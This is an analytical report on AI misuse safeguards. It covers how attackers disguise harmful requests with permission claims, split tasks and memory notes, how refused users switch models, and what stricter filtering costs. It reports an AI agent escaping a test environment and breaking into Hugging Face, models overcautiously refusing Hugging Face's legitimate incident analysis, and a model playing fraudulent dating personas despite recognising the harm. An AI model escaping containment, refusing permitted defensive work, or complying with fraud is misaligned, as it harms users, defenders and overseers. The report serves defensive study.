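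The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that any particular model is like this. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but they point out that weaknesses which once seemed contrived have later become real. In 2016, for example, someone used one to steal more than $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. That is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but the theorem doesn't show how often filters for existing models fail. Cohen's proof about viruses has the same limitation.

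The assumptions also exclude several defences that companies already use. The theorem does not apply to refusal training, because that is part of the model. It also does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, or to one that reads the model's internal activity, like the probe in Anthropic's latest system. Ball and colleagues similarly conclude that a system can't leave judgement to a separate, weaker program.

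They prove related results for more powerful filters, but some of these results assume that the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one. Another theorem shows that a filter reading both the prompt and the answer can fail when harm is hard to recognise from the answer, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Their example is a long business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain customers. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are usually much easier to recognise as harmful, so this theorem is a weak objection to judging answers in the cases that most jailbreak tests cover.

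For those cases, the limit set by identical requests matters more. That limit doesn't depend on cryptography, and it applies to every filter that sees only the text, including the model's own refusal training.

### What stricter filtering costs

Over-refusal rates depend heavily on which requests are counted. The 12 models that Wu and colleagues tested refused between 5% and 65% of harmless questions with alarming backgrounds, while Anthropic's latest classifier system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. These figures come from different systems, but a single filter could produce both, because few ordinary requests look harmful. If one request in 1,000 looks harmful and the filter refuses half of those, it refuses 0.05% of all traffic. Most people would never notice, but a security analyst or a virologist, whose requests nearly all look harmful, would have about half of them refused.

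In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It stole credentials and moved between internal clusters over a weekend. The company wanted to use language models to reconstruct what had happened from the log of the agent's actions, which had more than 17,000 entries. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company first tried leading commercial models. The requests contained large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

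In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly released model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers. It then finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days.

The intruder did not have this difficulty. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the break-in. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with refusals reduced and the usual classifiers switched off, and the models had escaped from the test environment to look for the test's solutions.

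The case is a poor test of whether filters stop attackers, because OpenAI had removed them on purpose. It is better evidence of how filters hinder defenders. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models, and advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an incident. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to switch models during an emergency, but a small company might have had to do without a model's help. There is no record of how much time Hugging Face lost.

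Judging the answer should have helped here. The requests were full of attack code, so a filter that judged the requests could be expected to block them. But the team wanted a timeline, a list of the credentials involved and a way to separate real damage from decoys, little of which would help an attacker. A filter that judged what the answer would enable could therefore have allowed most of the work.

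### Checking who is asking

Information about the sender might help separate attackers from legitimate users if the text of a request can't. OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, and by April was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the evidence for trusting them, as well as on the model.

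The same request then gets different answers from different accounts. In OpenAI's example about a known software flaw, an ordinary user of GPT-5.5 gets a warning or a safe completion, while a verified defender gets working code to test whether a fix works. If the defender asks GPT-5.5 to try the code on a live system, it gives only defensive help. A more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, carries out that request, but only for approved users under stronger checks. Verified defenders still can't get help with stealing passwords or spreading malware.

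Identity checks raise *C* in the formula for when disguise is worthwhile, because backing a pretext with a false or stolen identity takes more effort than typing a claim. The attacker also loses that identity when the company closes the account.

Verification also changes the odds for users who don't verify. Suppose 10,000 people send the same request and ten of them are attackers. To stop the ten, a filter has to refuse 9,990 legitimate users. If 9,000 of those users verify themselves and no attacker does, the unverified group has 990 legitimate users and the ten attackers. Attackers are now one in 100 of this group instead of one in 1,000, so refusing the group becomes easier to justify. But the 990 are worse off than before, and some of them will be students, hobbyists or people in countries where verification is difficult.

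According to OpenAI, an individual needs a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present, and may only test systems they own or have permission to test. The key makes an account harder to steal, but neither the key nor an identity document can show what the owner intends.

Verification may therefore select for a different disguise. Attackers could take over trusted accounts or recruit people who already have them, much as intruders on company networks turned from malware to valid passwords. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcements how often this happens or how many attackers the checks have stopped.

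Verification also has to happen before an emergency. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into the programme only after the break-in, when Hugging Face had already begun reconstructing the attack with GLM-5.2.

A user's history could help reveal a harmful task divided into harmless requests, because the requests may be recognisable when seen together, but the company has to be able to see that history. OpenAI says it may restrict its more permissive models for customers whose data it doesn't retain, and for those who reach its models through another company's platform, where it may know little about the user or the purpose. An attacker can also spread the requests over several accounts or use an open model. Anyone can run such a model privately, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, and then no company checks identity or keeps a history.

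## What attackers' own logs show, 2025–2026

AI coding tools often save a user's prompts on the user's own computer. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, published a study of prompt histories from people who had used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini for hacking, fraud or spam. These people had exposed the files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The histories show what people typed when they wanted the result and expected no audience, whereas bounty hunters know that a company is testing its filters, and forum users choose which jailbreaks to post. AI companies hold similar records on the accounts they ban, and publish some of what they find.

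### Mostly a claim of permission

Cisco Talos found that most of the time, the user claimed to have permission and the model went ahead, often without asking for evidence. Many users said they owned the equipment they wanted to attack. Others said the work was for a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. Talos found no sophisticated encoding.

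Some attackers saved the pretext so they wouldn't have to repeat it. One fraudster, probably a Russian speaker, stored a note in the model's long-term memory stating that every target was approved in advance, and the note then applied to all later sessions.

Attackers also split harmful tasks into parts or described them in neutral words. Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into networks, did both. It divided each attack among more than a dozen AI agents with narrow roles, so no agent had the whole plan. Its operators broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had resisted. Dividing the work may also have had an ordinary purpose, since developers of legitimate agents give each one a narrow job too. The neutral wording is better evidence of disguise, because Talos concluded that the operators chose it to avoid refusals.

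Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The pretexts varied with the work, but they usually gave a respectable reason for doing the same thing. A firm selling election manipulation in Malaysia presented its work as a defence against disinformation. A weapons designer in China claimed to be a supplier to the US defence industry.

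In one case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play the people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. No single conversation revealed the fraud. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still answered in character.

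Other requests succeeded with hardly any disguise. An office that Anthropic links to Chinese state security told Claude to play an intelligence analyst working for the state and had it write daily briefings on dissidents abroad.

### A refusal that came too late

One person in the Talos logs wanted software for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many devices until it stops working. The person claimed to be testing protection for a home network. After some questions about the target, the model wrote the software.

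The person then complained that devices were failing to connect, and mentioned that they were Android televisions. As more of them connected, the model's replies began to include objections. The person seemed to control nearly 2,000 televisions, but insisted they were virtual machines simulating real traffic. The objections continued, but the model had already supplied the basic tool.

The pretext worked until the requests contradicted it. A filter that reads the whole conversation can catch such a contradiction, but only once it appears, and by then the software was already running. The late refusals may still have limited the damage, because the person understood little of the code and needed the model's help with every repair, whereas an expert could have continued without it.

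A longer conversation doesn't always improve the model's judgment. Another user wanted to send a fake account notice to tens of millions of addresses to find out which ones still worked. The model objected that many recipients had never joined the user's website, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". It kept its main objection when the user argued that the mailing was legal, but withdrew it entirely when the user claimed that the addresses belonged to former members of the site. Some of the address lists carried other companies' names, which contradicted the claim. The user hadn't explained the names, but the model dismissed the contradiction by suggesting they were just internal labels.

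### What people did after a refusal

The bulk mailer's change of argument is a small example of adaptation. Axios reports that users in the Talos logs often got past an initial refusal by claiming they were authorised, and that some started a new session partway through a task.

Anthropic describes several similar changes. In one case, someone in Iran used free accounts to develop malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the person divided the work into small, ordinary-looking web development tasks over later sessions. This is the closest any of these reports comes to comparing *p* and *d*, the pass rates of plain and disguised requests. *p* was about 10% for this person's requests, but Anthropic gives no figure for the divided ones. If half of those passed, *d/p* would be 5. The person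 would also have needed many of those requests to pass to get a working tool.

When refused, the firm in Malaysia negotiated milder wording until it could keep building. A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic had Claude score a radio station's staff partly on their politics. After Claude's output flagged the political criterion, the propagandist gave it a neutral name and kept using it. A police academy student in China asked for a report on suppressing unrest and was refused. The student's second attempt produced guidance that named ten private citizens as people to control.

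OpenAI also saw Russian-language users ask ChatGPT for step-by-step coding help with malware after it had blocked their direct requests, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

These cases show that attackers do change their approach after refusals, and that the new version often looks more innocent. They can't be used to estimate how common this is, because Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel it had found and says they "aren't typical misuse".

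The nearest real-world equivalent of the automated searches came from an AI laboratory that wanted to train its own model on Claude's private reasoning, which Anthropic tries to keep from competitors. The laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the laboratory then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that had worked. The filter thus selected which techniques the attacker reused, much as in an evolutionary search. Anthropic doesn't say whether the successful requests looked more harmless than the others. Few criminals could run a test on this scale, and the reasoning wasn't dangerous in itself.

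Some refusals held. When one novice in the Talos logs asked a model to test a company's systems, the model often required proof of permission before continuing, though sometimes the novice only had to repeat that the work was for a bug bounty. Another model refused to run an exploit on a live website for a Brazilian user and asked for written authorisation, but in other sessions the same user only had to say "it's my own site". Claude declined to help with covert interrogation or large numbers of fake identities for an operation against Uyghurs in Syria, and Anthropic doesn't report that the operators got round those refusals. But Claude had already helped the operators profile people and write recruitment messages to them.

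### Why the disguises were so simple

The Talos logs can't establish that filters have selected for pretexts that take little effort, partly because the logs come from people who carelessly left their files exposed. These people may be just as careless about how they word a prompt. A more careful attacker might use better disguises and leave no logs.

The companies' reports have a similar gap, because they cover only the people the companies caught. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. These were a subset of the accounts banned that year, chosen because there was enough detail about what their users had done. The data would not include any disguise good enough to prevent detection.

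The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of people. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh using 29 accounts to produce fake news, and a campaign it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba that used more than 3,500. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of banned accounts but doesn't give their size.

Guru and colleagues found that the share of users who posed at least a medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. Filters may have been stopping amateurs and leaving the more dangerous attackers. But as with the shares in the malware reports, this share could have risen without any increase in dangerous users, if the number of low-risk accounts in the sample had fallen by about 60%. Guru and colleagues think the number of attackers is growing, and accept that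 better detection may explain part of the change in risk.

The highest-scoring attacker was behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. This attacker used Claude for 30 types of hacking technique, but dozens of medium-risk users each used it for about as many. This attacker differed from them by having Claude carry out long stretches of the attacks by itself, while people set the direction and made the most important decisions. That autonomy made the campaign dangerous, and a filter that checks one request at a time could easily miss it.

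The Talos study also doesn't count attempts, so nobody can calculate from it how much the pretexts helped. As a hypothetical example, suppose 60% of successful harmful requests came with a pretext. If 57% of all attempts had one, *d/p* would be about 1.1, and the pretexts would have made almost no difference. If only 20% of attempts had one, *d/p* would be 6.

People may also claim permission just because it is the first thing they think of. The person with the televisions used a pretext from the start, before the model had refused anything. Honest people explain themselves too. One researcher in the Talos logs, whom Talos judged to be legitimate, gave the model a detailed list of the systems that a real bounty programme allowed people to test, and the model helped to produce more than 40 findings. If honest security testers mention a bounty as often as criminals do, then criminals mentioning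 one is weak evidence that they learned to do this from refusals.

The order of events helps to separate these explanations. A claim made after a refusal is probably a response to it, as with the bulk mailer, who claimed ownership after the legal argument failed. A claim made at the start could be habit, a trick copied from someone else, or the truth.

Weak filters could also explain the simple disguises. If a plain claim usually works, a better disguise has little to add. Let *d₁* and *k₁* be the pass rate and capability cost of a simple disguise, *d₂* and *k₂* those of an elaborate one, and *C₁* and *C₂* the effort each takes. With *V* as the value of a full answer, the elaborate disguise is the better choice only if

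V · [(1−k₂)·d₂ − (1−k₁)·d₁] > C₂ − C₁

Suppose that a claim of ownership passes 80% of the time and doesn't affect the answer, while a cipher passes 95% of the time but reduces the answer's quality by a third. These numbers are also invented, though Zhu and colleagues measured a loss of about a third for complex ciphers. On average, an attempt with the cipher is then worth 63% of a full answer, compared with 80% for the claim, so the cipher would be the worse choice even if it took no extra effort. If a stricter filter cut the claim's pass rate to 10%, the cipher would be ahead by 53% of a full answer, and it would suit anyone who valued the answer at more than about twice the extra effort. The same attacker could therefore type a one-sentence claim into a coding tool but use an elaborate disguise, of the kind testers have found, against a strong classifier.

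There is some evidence that attackers put in more effort when they need it to get past a filter. About 65% of the users Guru and colleagues studied had asked Claude to help hide malicious code, for instance from antivirus software. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. The Talos users are a different group, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that their prompts were simple because simple prompts worked.

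A stricter filter would also refuse more honest testers. Talos's Nick Biasini raises this problem in IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* but doesn't see a clear way to solve it.

### Where blocked users went

In the second case from the Talos logs, a Spanish-speaking user set up an AI agent to find flaws in Telegram Mini Apps, small programs that run inside the messaging service, apparently to steal cryptocurrency. The instructions described the agent as a criminal hacker, so the user made no attempt to look harmless. The model resisted. The user spent a long time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly.

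In at least one case, the agent copied an app's database, which held data on more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records. The refusals delayed the user, but there is no sign they prevented any of this. Cisco Talos doesn't name either model, so it is hard to say how much capability, if any, the user lost by switching.

Anthropic describes three more cases of possible displacement, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another.

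| Who was blocked | What they used instead | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers of a smear campaign against a Japanese politician | Tools other than ChatGPT | The campaign went ahead but attracted almost no attention |
| A platform serving virologists in countries where Claude is unavailable | Other companies' more permissive models | At least one worrying research project continued |
| A researcher working on bird flu | Two of Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help |
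| Zhipu, a Chinese AI company collecting answers about hacking | An older Claude model and another US company's model | It continued collecting, with unknown benefit |

In October 2025, someone with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister of Japan. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same person asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found matching posts online, but the most popular image had only 108 views. According to the user's reports, the wider programme had hundreds of staff and its own copies of Chinese models. It could probably have run the campaign without ChatGPT, so the refusal may have changed very little.

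Anthropic withholds most details of the biology cases and doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm. Its classifier blocked every exchange about a project to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform's developers responded by automatically sending other models the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the developers presented it as a way to reduce over-refusal. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days.

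The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argues that its classifiers forced the researcher to use these weaker models, and that they helped much less than a stronger one would have. That would make displacement far less harmful than a move to an equally capable model. However, Anthropic doesn't mention any failed attempts by the researcher to use stronger models, so the researcher may have chosen the weaker ones for other reasons, such as price.

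The evidence about motive is clearest for Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), whose open model Hugging Face used after its break-in. Zhipu first tried to collect answers from Claude Fable. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's employees switched to the other two models expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, which makes its newest safeguards look effective and a competitor look dishonest.

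Using several models isn't always a sign of displacement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that attackers increasingly combine models, citing a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. The dating-app studio likewise used Claude for conversation and other models for pictures and short replies. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers were using cheap open models, but the low price is reason enough to use one, even for an attacker who has never been refused.

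People also don't always choose the least restricted tool. The two groups in OpenAI's June 2026 report worked from China and had to use a VPN, which hides a user's location, to reach ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a dissident for one group. When the other group asked for a system to monitor people's posts, ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. OpenAI could not tell why the groups hadn't used Chinese models.

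Some attackers use someone else's account instead of switching to another model. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations for a month using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. The activist mixed these requests with the real owners' traffic and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. A stolen key hides who is sending a request, so it could mislead a filter that relies on a customer's good record. But stolen keys also let attackers use Claude without paying, and Anthropic doesn't say that refusals led the activist to use them.

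In most of these cases, people turned elsewhere after a refusal. That share can't be compared directly with the 26% of instances in which the review by Guerette and Bowers found displacement of crime, because the review also counted instances in which evaluators looked for displacement and found none. AI companies and security researchers write about users who did something notable, so their case studies rarely include someone who gave up after one refusal. To get a comparable figure, researchers would have to follow a random sample of refused users across several companies' services, and they would still miss anyone who moved to a model on a private computer.

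Guerette and Bowers found that projects' benefits spread beyond their targets about as often as displacement occurred. Something similar can happen when AI companies share information. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform after a ban, and the tip led Anthropic to an account mass-producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. Anthropic removed the account before the posts had reached anyone outside a small network of fake accounts and local influencers.
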